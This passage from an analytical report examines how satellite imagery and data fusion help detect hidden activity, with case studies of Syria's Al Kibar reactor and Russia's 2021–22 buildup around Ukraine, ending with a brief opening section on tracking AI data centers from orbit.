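where *d* is the number of ships per square kilometer. Suppose a ship stops broadcasting, and a satellite later finds a ship near its predicted position. In Weissman and colleagues' test, the forecast was off by about 1.5 kilometers after one hour and 7.2 kilometers after six. In the protected areas that Raynor's team studied, with one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers, a circle with a radius of 7.2 kilometers would contain 0.008 other ships on average. The ship in the image is almost certainly the right one. In the busy waters west of Korea, with 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometers, the same circle would contain 6.5 other ships. Even after one hour, the smaller circle would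 contain about 0.3.

The same reasoning applies to a search on land. Take the earlier example of a country of 1 million square kilometers with 20,000 new construction sites a year. Suppose the defender also has 5,000 records of unusual deliveries and 5,000 of unidentified radio signals, and looks for sites with a record of each kind within a distance *r* and within 15 days before or after work began. If the records are unrelated and spread evenly over the area *A*, the chance that a particular record matches a particular site is

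*q* = (π*r*²/*A*) × (30/365).

The expected number of chance matches is 20,000 × 5,000 × *q* with one kind of record, and 20,000 × (5,000 × *q*)² with both. Human activity is not spread evenly, so the last column of the table shows the results if everything falls within 5 percent of the country.

| Chance matches per year | Spread evenly | In 5% of the land |
|---|---|---|
| Site and delivery, within 1 km | 26 | 520 |
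| Site, delivery and signal, within 1 km | 0.03 | 13 |
| Site and delivery, within 5 km | 650 | 13,000 |
| Site, delivery and signal, within 5 km | 21 | 8,300 |

A third source helps a great deal when the locations are precise. Requiring it to match within 1 kilometer reduces 520 chance matches to 13, which an analyst could investigate in a few weeks. A 5-kilometer limit helps much less, because most sites in a crowded area have an unrelated delivery or signal nearby. Atwood wants analysts to treat a report that covers a whole city as just as viable as one with exact coordinates. Such a report may well be true, but thousands of them in an automated search will match almost everything in the city.

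The real numbers would be worse than those in the table because the records are related: ordinary construction also involves both machinery orders and radio use. A defender would need records that rarely accompany innocent construction, such as purchases of equipment for making rocket fuel, but a careful builder would try hardest to hide those.

### From open water to crowded land

A steel ship at sea is unusually easy for radar to detect, but the method already struggles near the coast. Paolo and colleagues excluded everything within 1 kilometer of shore because rocks and uncertain coastlines caused too many false detections. Radar images also show moving objects in the wrong place, so a car on a coastal highway can appear more than a kilometer away, sometimes in the water. Removing such cars eliminated about 1 percent of all detections. On land, roofs, fences and vehicles produce bright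 spots nearly everywhere, so a program that looks only for brightness would be useless.

Software on land therefore has to look for change over time. The *Nature* study did this for offshore structures. The team removed moving ships by taking the median of six months of radar images, updated every month. GeoWATCH did the same with a year of its images. A new platform would take about three months to appear in the six-month median. By the end of 2021, the team had found about 28,000 structures. A neural network sorted candidates into oil structures, wind turbines, other structures and false detections with almost 99 percent accuracy. The sorting was easy partly because oil structures and wind turbines in the main producing areas made up 86 percent of the total. Sorting new buildings on land would be harder, because a large one could be any of hundreds of things.

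Buildings also have no transponders. The nearest equivalent is paperwork such as building permits, grid connections and company registrations, which is often incomplete. If permits accounted for 95 percent of the 20,000 new sites, 1,000 would remain, and most of those would be innocent, just as most untracked ships are. A secret plant with a permit for a fertilizer factory would drop off the list because it would have a matching record, like the tanker with a false position. A better clue is a record that doesn't fit the site, such as a warehouse permit for a building with a power line big enough for a steel mill. The ship software already makes a simple check of this kind when it rejects a match between a large radar object and a small boat's broadcast.

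Buildings are easier to photograph repeatedly than ships because they don't move. Nobody has to forecast a building's position, and a second satellite can photograph it the next day or the next week. Each new image adds to what analysts know about the building, whereas a ship may be gone by the next pass. The four hours that Operation Nightwatch took would be quick for a ship, but most factories don't require that speed, since the longer delay is in noticing the site at all.

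Declared construction projects could also serve the same purpose as broadcasting ships. A defender could check what share of them its software had found and use that to estimate how many undeclared sites it had missed. The estimate would hold only if undeclared sites looked like declared ones from above. If a builder put up a roof before digging, or worked mainly underground, the defender could greatly underestimate how many sites it had missed.

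## Syria's hidden reactor: seeing a building without knowing its purpose

A defender that finds an undeclared building still has to work out what it is for. In 2005 or 2006, US analysts noticed a large building under construction at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates River in eastern Syria. They had clear satellite images, but they didn't learn it held a nuclear reactor until spring 2007, when Israel showed them photographs from inside.

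The public record of this case is unusually detailed. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) records what US officials knew and when they knew it. Israel gave its own account in 2018, when it first admitted bombing the building. Both governments wanted credit for the discovery, and some of their dates differ, but they broadly agree on the order of events.

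### Six years from the first groundwork to proof

Syria was building a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor with North Korea's help. This type of reactor can run on natural uranium and produces plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon. According to the US officials, no country except North Korea had built one in 35 years, and North Korea's was at Yongbyon, the center of its weapons program.

| Date | Event |
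|---|---|
| About 2001 | Construction begins |
| 2003 | US analysts judge that North Korea's dealings with Syria are probably nuclear, but don't know where any work is taking place |
| 2005 | New information points to the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005 or 2006 | A search of satellite images finds the building |
| Mid-2006 | Israeli military intelligence asks the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, for help |
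| Early March 2007 | The Mossad obtains photographs of the interior |
| April 2007 | Israel shows the photographs to the United States |
| June 2007 | The CIA's director tells President George W. Bush that the building is a reactor |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the pump house and water pipeline |
| September 6, 2007 | Israel destroys the reactor |

The account of events from March to June 2007 comes from *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with about two dozen officials. The date of the request to the Mossad comes from *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019).

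Between four and six years passed before anyone noticed the building. If it was found at the start of 2006, the middle of the period the officials gave, US analysts then took about 15 months to learn its purpose. Depending on the actual date, this could have taken anywhere from four to 27 months. The whole delay was about six years, and learning the building's purpose probably took up about a fifth of it.

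Some accounts describe earlier clues. *IDF official* (Shoval, 2018) quotes Dror Shalom, then head of the Syrian department of Israeli military intelligence. He said his officers first suspected a nuclear program in 2003 or 2004 from "bits and pieces of information," and that the idea sounded outrageous. Oleson repeats a report that the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of phone calls between North Korea and Al Kibar itself in the spring of 2004. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that they still had no exact location in 2005. If the report is correct, the search for the building could have started a year sooner.

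Israelis still disagree about whether this was an intelligence failure. Harel and Benn's *No Longer a Secret* reports that several senior intelligence officials consider it the worst since the Yom Kippur War of 1973, because Israel missed the construction for years in a country it was watching closely. Amos Yadlin, who led Israeli military intelligence in 2007, rejects this in INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* because his service found the reactor before it started running. He is judging the warning time rather than the detection delay that the critics object to. Israel had about five months between the photographs and the completion of the water system, after which Syria could have started the reactor at any time. That was enough time for an air strike, but a country that built faster would have finished the reactor before Israel could strike.

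### What the roof and walls hid

The reactor at Yongbyon is easy to recognize from above. Its building has a tall central hall surrounded by lower sections. *Syria's Short Stack* (2008), a post on arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis's blog Arms Control Wonk, also points out a thin stack that vents carbon dioxide and a wide cooling tower. Al Kibar had neither. It didn't need a tower because it would have drawn cold water from the river and returned the hot water through a second pipe.

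The building at Al Kibar originally had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon. After finishing the main hall, the builders added a light roof and thin outer walls, which turned it into a plain box that Israeli analysts called "the Cube." It stood in a canyon, behind an earth mound that blocked the view from below. The builders put the water tank underground and disguised the ventilation and power lines. According to *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Syrian engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths."

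The timing of the disguise mattered as much as its quality. When US analysts searched their archive, the only good overhead images they found showed the building after its outer walls and roof were in place, so they had none of the most revealing stage of construction.

### How analysts infer purpose

Analysts compare an unidentified building with what they would expect to see at each kind of facility. Al Kibar lacked most of the usual signs of a reactor.

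| Clue | What analysts would expect at a reactor | What they found at Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A distinctive hall, often with a stack or cooling tower | A plain box with walls about as long as Yongbyon's |
| Power | A large electrical supply | No visible power lines |
| Water | A large cooling system | Pipes to the river, but only from the spring of 2007 |
| Security | Fences, guards and air defenses | No fences or air defenses |
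| Organizations | Nuclear specialists and suppliers | North Korean nuclear officials in the region and suspicious cargo |

Lewis considers the missing security one of the most interesting parts of the case. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Strike on Al Kibar* (2018), he explains that satellite image analysts use fences and missile batteries to decide which sites are important. Syria left both out and relied on the site's remote location.

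The links to North Korea, which came from other kinds of intelligence, were more useful. Senior officials from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korea tried to buy a part for a gas-cooled reactor, which US analysts believe was for Al Kibar. These clues suggested a nuclear project somewhere in Syria, but not what kind. According to the podcast, Israeli analysts first looked for a centrifuge plant like the one Libya had bought parts for, then debated whether the Cube was such a plant or a reactor.

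US analysts also tried to rule out other explanations. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, described their method in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). They listed the possible purposes and looked for facts that contradicted each one:

- **An oil-fired power plant** would have needed fuel storage, turbines and power lines.
- **An irrigation or water treatment plant** would have needed pipes leading away from the site.
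- **A research reactor** made little sense, because Syria already had facilities better suited to research.
- **A North Korean reactor on Syrian soil**, built to replace Yongbyon, was harder to exclude. The analysts examined this possibility at length and judged it unlikely.

The Mossad's photographs settled what the building was for. Its agents had entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, and copied about three dozen pictures from his computer. The pictures showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods that closely matched the one in North Korea's Yongbyon reactor.

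Bush wanted certainty because US intelligence had wrongly concluded a few years earlier that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts therefore checked whether the photographs showed the building in the satellite images. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls, and traced a ventilation duct from one room to the window where it came out. A separate CIA team, assigned to challenge the conclusion, concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one. About two months passed between Israel's disclosure and Hayden's report to Bush in June.

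### Why one photograph outweighed many clues

A short calculation shows why the photographs mattered so much. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a building is a reactor after an analyst learns something new:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence if it is a reactor) / *P*(evidence if it is not).

Suppose an analyst gives a building a 5 percent chance of being a reactor, or odds of 1 to 19. Pipes then appear between the building and a river. If 80 percent of reactors and 40 percent of other large buildings by a river have such pipes, the odds double to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 percent.

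The analyst then obtains photographs of a reactor vessel inside the building. Suppose the chance of getting such pictures is 90 percent if the building is a reactor and 0.1 percent if it isn't. The odds that it is a reactor rise by a factor of 900, to about 95 to 1, a probability of 99 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that someone would supply convincing fakes of an innocent building, the factor is only 18 and the probability rises to 65 percent. The CIA matched the windows and ducts, which made a fake much less likely.

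Weak evidence can also add up. Eleven independent clues that each double the odds would raise the probability from 5 to 99 percent, but clues are rarely independent. At Al Kibar, the lack of a stack, power lines and fences partly reflected a single decision to hide the reactor. An analyst who treated each absence as separate evidence that the building was not a reactor would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

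### A reactor, but for what?

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had long cooperated on nuclear matters. Before the strike, they had medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build it, but only low confidence that Syria wanted it for weapons.

US intelligence agencies believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for the plutonium. They gave this judgment a low confidence rating because they lacked direct evidence. A weapons program would also need a source of uranium fuel and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel, and they had found neither. Because of this low rating, Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless US intelligence agencies said it was a weapons program. According to an account quoted by Arms Control Wonk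 (2011), Hayden later said he had emphasized the uncertainty to discourage a strike.

Syria cleared the Al Kibar site before letting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visit for one day in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of man-made uranium. The agency later reported graphite there too and concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to Oleson. These findings did not show what the reactor was for. Shetty (2025) reports that the agency found uranium particles in 2024 samples from one of three sites linked to the reactor, and that some were consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 Syria's new leaders gave the inspectors unrestricted access. In August 2026, inspectors examined about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons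 in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA also identified the plant that had made the fuel.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a third site was for "planned reprocessing activities." A week later, the IAEA's director general said the reactor had been configured for weapons (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). US analysts had reached the same conclusion with low confidence nineteen years earlier.

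Better searching might have found the fuel plant before 2007, depending on when Syria built it. It would have helped less with reprocessing, because that part of the program may still have been only a plan, with no building for satellites to photograph.

### Measuring activity at Natanz

Stanford researchers used Orbital Insight's software to count vehicles at Natanz, where the purpose was much clearer. Natanz was already Iran's best-known enrichment site. An explosion had damaged a centrifuge assembly hall there in July 2020, and two months later Iran announced that it would build a replacement in the nearby mountains.

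This knowledge helped the researchers interpret the vehicle counts, which they published in *Janes Intelligence Review* in June 2021. The software tracked vehicles outside the main site and at a construction support area to the south. Defense One reports that when the numbers fell in the spring of 2021, the researchers concluded that most of the construction was complete and that workers would fit out the hall next.

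At an unidentified site, the same drop could have meant that the builders had finished, run out of money or moved underground. Similar counts at Al Kibar might have helped analysts estimate when Syria would finish the building, but they would have looked much the same for a reactor, a water plant or an army depot. James Crawford, Orbital Insight's founder, said that subject experts had done the Iran analysis and that methods for combining different kinds of data were still fairly specific to each problem.

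### Naming a building from its image

Software is better at recognizing ordinary buildings. One standard test is Functional Map of the World, an IARPA-sponsored dataset of more than a million images in 63 categories, including factories, military facilities and nuclear power plants. By 2024, specialized models chose the right category for nearly 80 percent of test images. Current models can probably do better, but the test covers mostly finished buildings that nobody tried to disguise. Al Kibar had no visible dome or cooling towers, the features a model might have learned to use to recognize nuclear plants.

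Newer work aims to have models explain a site as it develops. The 2026 dataset by Ramirez and colleagues turns SMART's construction labels into questions about the type of construction, its phase and what it may become. It has 21,837 images and about 2.3 million pairs that show a site on two dates. The researchers describe how they train a model to answer these questions but give no test scores, so the dataset doesn't yet show how often a model can identify an unfinished building's purpose.

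Even a high score would be weak evidence about secret sites. The building at Al Kibar was roughly 50 meters on each side, so it would span only about 5 pixels in the dataset's Sentinel-2 images. Sharper images would help, but a model also needs examples to learn from, and there was only one recent family of reactors like this one. Data centers pose a different problem because they are common but can look alike from outside, whatever their computers are doing.

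### Could AI have identified the reactor sooner?

The case for AI starts with the records US agencies already had. The officials said that information from 2001 helped them understand older reports they had collected "but not quite understood," and so trace North Korea's nuclear dealings with Syria back to about 1997. Software could have searched every report for such connections continuously. When the building appeared in the images, the software could have compared its dimensions with Yongbyon's, retrieved the attempted purchase of a reactor part and listed the evidence against each rival explanation within hours.

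That might have made a reactor the leading theory in 2006 instead of 2007, and could have led to an earlier search for proof. The break-in in Vienna came about eight months after Israeli military intelligence's request to the Mossad, so an earlier request might have produced the photographs sooner. But agents still had to find the right person and get access to his computer, and nobody has disclosed whether the photographs were on it a year earlier.

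The counterargument is that the decisive evidence wasn't visible from above. Hayden, however, argued that his analysts would have identified the reactor without the photographs, because the cooling pipes that appeared in the spring of 2007 would have left "little doubt." Lewis doubts that satellite images could have settled the matter. *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) provides a partial test. Albright and Brannan found the building in a commercial image from August 10, 2007, when the pump house was complete. Although they already knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria, they wrote only that the building "may house a reactor."

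Hayden's analysts had secret reports that Albright and Brannan lacked, so he could be right. Even if he is, the pipes would have revealed the reactor at about the same time as the photographs did. A program that interpreted every available image perfectly would therefore have identified the reactor not much sooner than the Mossad did.

Earlier images could have made a much bigger difference. Today, Planet's daily passes would probably catch the building before the false walls went up. It would span only 10 to 16 pixels, too few to identify it, but after an alert a sharper satellite could photograph the exposed hall while it still looked like Yongbyon's. Such images could have shortened the delay by years, provided that a person or program picked out the site from all the other construction in Syria. However, a builder who expects daily images can put up the outer shell first and do the revealing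 work underneath it.

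## Russia's buildup around Ukraine, 2021–2022

When Russia gathered its army around Ukraine in 2021, anyone who saw the pictures could recognize the tanks, whereas at Al Kibar US analysts had pictures of a building for months without knowing what it was. By mid-October, about four months before the attack on February 24, 2022, US intelligence had concluded that Russia was planning a full-scale invasion. French, German and Ukrainian officials knew about the same troops, but many of them doubted until the last hours that Russia would invade.

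Observers had to judge whether forces were gathering, whether those forces could invade, and whether President Vladimir Putin would order an invasion. They answered these three questions at very different times.

### The spring deployment

In April 2021, US intelligence saw large numbers of Russian troops and vehicles moving toward the Ukrainian border. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites Ukrainian estimates of up to 80,000 troops. Russia called the deployment a surprise check of its forces. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, later said that Putin had clearly been considering military action, possibly a limited incursion. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, collects her recollection and many others from oral histories and press reports. After Putin met President Joe Biden in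 Geneva in June, the White House believed the crisis was over.

Most of the soldiers had gone back to their bases, but some of the equipment stayed. The Intercept (2022) reported that US intelligence realized this would make it easier for Russia to mobilize quickly later. The 41st Combined Arms Army, which is based in Siberia, left its vehicles at the Pogonovo training ground near Voronezh, in western Russia. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that tracks the Russian military through public information, pointed out that the vehicles had taken several weeks to arrive from Siberia, while the soldiers could return in days. The threat would have seemed to recede in May to anyone counting only soldiers, but a count of vehicles would have shown that Russia had kept in place the part of its preparations that took longest.

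### The return in autumn

In September 2021, Russia held Zapad, a large exercise with Belarus. Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that its size and mix of forces were unusual and took their concerns to General Mark Milley, the top US military officer. Other agencies were reaching similar conclusions.

Biden's advisers briefed him in mid-October. According to Jones, their assessment combined intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. It covered where the Russian forces were, what supplies they were stockpiling and how they planned to attack. The plan was for two forces to come from the north and take Kyiv within days, while others advanced from the east and from Crimea. Some officials still thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine, but most of the evidence pointed to an attack.

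People without secret sources learned of the buildup later and knew much less about it. Russian units had been moving since late September, according to a Politico story that Apostrophe (2021) summarized. In October, free Sentinel-1 radar images showed the vehicle park at Pogonovo emptying. On October 30, *The Washington Post* reported a new buildup, citing officials and outside analysts. Two days later, journalists published Maxar images showing tanks and self-propelled guns at a camp near Yelnya, farther north.

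The Conflict Intelligence Team worked out how some of the vehicles had traveled. It collected videos of military trains from social media and looked up the railcars in a commercial tracking service, which showed three trains heading for Yelnya. The group found this worrying but saw no clear evidence of preparations for an offensive.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was more skeptical about the same movements. Its *Russian Military Movements Unlikely Preparing for Imminent Offensive against Ukraine* argued that the army was probably moving from field camps to a base with proper facilities for the winter. Ukraine's defense ministry had also said on November 1 that it had seen no Russian units moving to the border.

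The Conflict Intelligence Team and the Institute for the Study of War disagreed about a video of tanks on a train in Kursk. The team identified the tanks as a type used by a division based near Moscow, which meant that Russia was sending new forces. The institute thought the video probably showed the 41st Army changing camps. On November 11, Janes (2021), a defense intelligence company, reported at least 60 tanks from the Moscow area at a station near Voronezh. New forces were therefore moving, although the institute was right that no attack was imminent.

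### Warnings to allies and the public

Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at the G20 summit in Rome on October 30 and 31. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November, Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. CIA director William Burns also went to Moscow early that month to warn Putin against attacking, and came home believing Putin had already decided to invade. But in December, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the intelligence showed Putin had not yet decided.

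Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in mid-November. Those from Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her assessment, but several others did not. On November 20, Ukraine's head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, publicly predicted an attack in January or February and said his service's estimate nearly matched the American one.

On December 3, *The Washington Post* reported a US intelligence forecast that Russia could attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. Officials had given the newspaper a declassified document with satellite photographs. About 70,000 troops were already in place, so the photographs could show fewer than half of the forecast total. The rest of the estimate must have come largely from knowledge of Russian plans, which an outsider with the same images would not have had.

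Public evidence kept growing that month. *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), compared images of Yelnya from early November and early December and found more equipment there. A later DFRLab article, *Russia continues to expand military presence near Ukraine border* (2021), included a Capella radar image of a camp about 15 kilometers from Ukraine.

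### January and February 2022

Burns met Zelensky in Kyiv on January 12 and told him that Russia planned to attack the capital from Belarus and seize Hostomel airport to fly in troops. On January 28, the US government revealed that Russia was building field hospitals and sending blood to the border area. Soldiers on an exercise need some medical care, but donated red blood cells last only about six weeks, so large supplies suggest that an army expects casualties soon. Commercial images also showed some of the supporting units, and The Economist reported before the invasion that outsiders could see field hospitals and engineers moving into place.

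Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia had more than 150,000 troops near Ukraine and would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. After that, it wrote, "only a political decision is required." On February 10, US agencies told the White House to expect an attack around February 16 or 17. Russia then claimed to be withdrawing some units, but US officials said it had added perhaps 7,000 troops.

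On February 18, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and that the attack could come within days, Michigan Public (2022) reported. By then, US intelligence had warned of several dates, including January 20, that had passed without an attack. The last date it gave, around February 22, was two days early. On the evening of February 22, about a day before the invasion began, officials in Washington gave Ukraine's foreign minister details of the Russian units, their targets and the planned order of events.

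### A traffic jam near Belgorod

Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute, which had found the Yumen silo field the year before, saw the first movement in public data. On February 22, 2022, graduate student Steven De La Fuente noticed a Russian armored unit in a Capella radar image taken near Belgorod, a Russian city close to the border. The vehicles stood in formation beside a highway instead of in a camp. A colleague, Tricia White, then found a TikTok video of the same unit. *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (White, 2022) gives a first-hand account.

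According to Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, Lewis told several reporters that the invasion would start within 24 to 48 hours, but they thought the radar image looked blurry and didn't use it. A little after 5 p.m. on February 23 in California (3 a.m. on February 24 in Ukraine), another student, John Ford, checked Google Maps and saw a traffic jam exactly where the unit had been. The students hesitated, but Lewis posted, "Someone's on the move." They watched the jam creep toward the border, and about an hour later Putin announced a "special military operation."

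Google's software estimates traffic from the movement of phones. The phones in this jam probably belonged to civilians stuck at roadblocks while the army passed, according to Arab News' *How commercial satellites are shaping the Ukraine conflict*. An accident or roadworks could have produced the same red line on the map. Lewis told Vice that the team had used satellite images from the preceding days to interpret it. The traffic data gave the public about an hour's notice, while the radar image and the video had given the team more than a day.

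### Three judgments at different times

The table shows when different observers reached each judgment, based on the public record. French military intelligence represents the skeptical allies because its leaders later described their reasoning in some detail.

| Judgment | US intelligence | French military intelligence | Researchers using public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces are gathering | September | September | Late October |
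| They could invade | Mid-October, as a forecast for winter | Before February 23; exact date not public | By February |
| Putin will order it | Planning clear by mid-October; Biden "convinced" by February 18 | February 23 | February 22–23, for Lewis's team |

US intelligence recognized a planned invasion about three weeks after the movements of late September, leaving 19 weeks of warning. French military intelligence took almost five months to accept that an invasion was coming, by which time it was only hours away. Both had followed the buildup since the Zapad exercise, so better pictures of Russian vehicles would not have eliminated this difference in timing.

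The judgment of whether Russia could invade was delayed partly because the buildup itself took time. In December 2021, many of the troops had not yet arrived, so no analysis could have found a full invasion force. But the plan existed months before the force was ready, so someone with access to it could warn of an invasion much earlier.

### Why officials who saw the troops doubted the invasion

As in Czechoslovakia in 1968, the troops at the border could have been there to invade or only to frighten. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance of invasion. If Russia would gather this many troops in 95 percent of real invasions and 80 percent of bluffs, seeing them raises the chance only to 23 percent. If the analyst then obtains detailed attack plans that would turn up in 80 percent of invasions and 10 percent of bluffs, the chance rises to 70 percent. An ally that hasn't seen the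 plans, or doesn't trust the people describing them, stays at 23 percent, even if it counts the tanks more accurately.

The United States shared much intelligence with its allies but withheld much of the raw material to protect its sources. Germany and France asked for more proof. They also remembered that US intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Britain could agree more easily because it had verified the assessment independently, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

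French analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. At NATO, French and German officials argued that the force was too small to occupy the country. These views were reasonable, and the claims about cost and occupation proved correct, but the analysts and officials wrongly assumed that Putin saw the costs the same way. France's head of military intelligence lost his post in March 2022, reportedly over poor briefings on the threat.

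Germany's position in January 2022 was close to the American one. Bruno Kahl, who ran its foreign intelligence service, said Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. Diplomacy was still under way, and Kahl saw many possible outcomes, including an effort to destabilize the government in Kyiv. But shortly before the invasion he reportedly told CIA director William Burns that Russia would not invade, and he was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

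Zelensky had more to lose from a false alarm than his allies. He feared that public warnings would cause panic, drive people abroad and damage the economy, and one estimate put the cost above $15 billion. Mobilizing the army might also have given Putin an excuse to attack. Zelensky found the early warnings too vague and wondered why the United States had not sent more advanced weapons if the danger was so urgent. His public calm is therefore weak evidence of what he privately believed, although an adviser close to him recalled thinking until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

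Ukrainian commanders prepared for fighting, but they expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where the war had continued since 2014. They thought the ground north of Kyiv was poor for an offensive and that the Russian forces there were a diversion. Ukraine had been warned of this route in January, but its commanders interpreted the visible troops based on their experience of the war in Donbas. As a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders north of the capital by 12 to 1 at the start of the invasion.

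### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

US and British analysts correctly predicted the invasion, but they greatly underestimated Ukraine's resistance. US officials thought Kyiv could fall within days. One prewar US estimate was that 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers would die. By August 2023, US officials privately put Russian losses at 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

Gustafson and colleagues suggest several reasons why analysts overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's. The Afghan government had collapsed in August 2021, which may have made analysts reluctant to trust another US partner to fight. Russia's operations in Crimea and Syria had made its army look better than it was. Analysts could count tanks and aircraft but not training, morale or the quality of command. They also appear to have known more about Russia than about Ukraine. Lieutenant General Scott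 Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment."

Some clues pointed to Russia's weakness. US analysts were puzzled that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that many soldiers did not seem to know they were about to fight. This secrecy helped hide Putin's intentions, but it also left his army badly prepared. The army had enough supplies for no more than about four days of operations.

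The skeptics in Paris and Berlin had a more accurate view of how hard the war would be, and this led them to the wrong forecast. Putin appears to have believed that Ukraine would hardly resist. To predict his decision, an analyst had to understand his mistaken picture of the war as well as the actual military balance.

### The small part that software played

As far as the public record shows, automated analysis played only a small part in the warning. In the accounts that Jones collects, including reporting from 2026, analysts put together the key evidence from spies, intercepts and satellites. No AI system appears in his chronology of the months before the invasion. Agencies may have used software to sort images or translate intercepts without disclosing it, but none of the officials he quotes credits such software with the main finding.

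The Decoder reports that, according to a source in British Defence Intelligence, algorithms like those in Raven Sentry, the US tool for predicting attacks in Afghanistan, would have helped before Russia's invasion if they had been available. Maven's first chance to support a conventional ground war came only after the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent.

In September 2021, image recognition software from the French company Preligens counted and identified military equipment at Russia's Zapad exercise. *An eye on Russian "war games"* (Barotte, 2021) describes the software marking armored vehicles at an airfield in Kaliningrad. Such software could save analysts many hours over a large exercise, but France's later mistake had little to do with counting equipment.

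SpaceKnow's *Long-term monitoring of Russian activities on the Luninets Airbase* reports that the company's software identified 32 Su-25 attack aircraft at the base in Belarus on February 11, 2022. An image from eight days earlier had shown no military activity there. The change was important, but a person could have counted the aircraft in one picture within minutes, and by then the United States had been warning of an invasion for months.

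Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a US company, used generative AI to predict the invasion with 80 percent certainty four months in advance for an unnamed US government client. That would have been in late October, slightly after Biden's advisers had briefed him. The forecast might still have been valuable as a second opinion, especially if it used mostly public data that allies could check. But one correct forecast doesn't show how often the system predicts wars that never happen.

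### What more automation could have added

AI would have saved the most time for people without secret sources. The vehicles at Pogonovo began leaving in early October, and the press reported a new buildup on October 30. Software that checked radar images of known Russian bases could probably have flagged the emptying vehicle park by mid-October, about two weeks before the press report. It would not have needed to search all of Russia, because the army was using known training grounds and garrisons. US intelligence had noticed the unusual forces in September, so the same software would have added days at most to its 19-week warning.

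Automation could also have produced better evidence for skeptical allies. A program could have tracked field hospitals, fuel depots and bridging equipment at dozens of sites and compared them with what Russia had brought to earlier exercises. Sharing commercial images exposes no secret source, so any government could have checked the results. This might have persuaded some officials that Russia was preparing to fight, though Russia could also have sent field hospitals as part of a bluff.

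In the final hours before the invasion, software could have watched the roads beside every known Russian camp for unusual traffic, so that detection did not depend on a student checking Google Maps. Ukrainian commanders would have quickly seen where columns were moving. They would have gained perhaps an hour or two of warning, enough to move aircraft or alert troops but not to mobilize the country.

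Software would have had much more trouble predicting Putin's decision to invade. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that no AI system could then reliably predict geopolitical crises. They named the choices of individual leaders and the shortage of consistent data about past crises as the two main obstacles. AI has improved a great deal since their report, and a current model might combine speeches, intercepts and troop movements better than an analyst could in 2021. But it would still have to predict the decision of a leader who confided in very few people and may not have made a final decision until February 2022.

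Cynthia Grabo, a US specialist in warning intelligence, observed that once troops are in position, commanders usually need to issue the order to attack only a few hours ahead. A defender that waits for proof of the order may therefore have almost no warning time, even if it can read all the enemy's communications. NATO's members partly avoided this problem in late 2021 when, after about a month of US briefings, they agreed to begin planning for an invasion even though they still disagreed about whether it would happen.

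## Tracking AI data centers from orbit

A buildup of AI itself requires data centers. The largest are hard to miss because they draw as much electricity as a small city and need rows of large fans to remove heat. But the chips are indoors, so satellite images can't show what they are computing. The images are often enough to tell whether a building is a data center and can suggest that it runs AI, but they rarely identify who is using it.

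Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, found that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate the record more than triples in a year, so someone with year-old information would underestimate the largest site by about 70 percent. Some proposals for deterring dangerous AI projects depend on rivals being able to watch each other's data centers.

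### From a news story to a satellite image

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. It counts several buildings as one data center if they run specialized AI chips, share an operator or hardware owner, and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometers.

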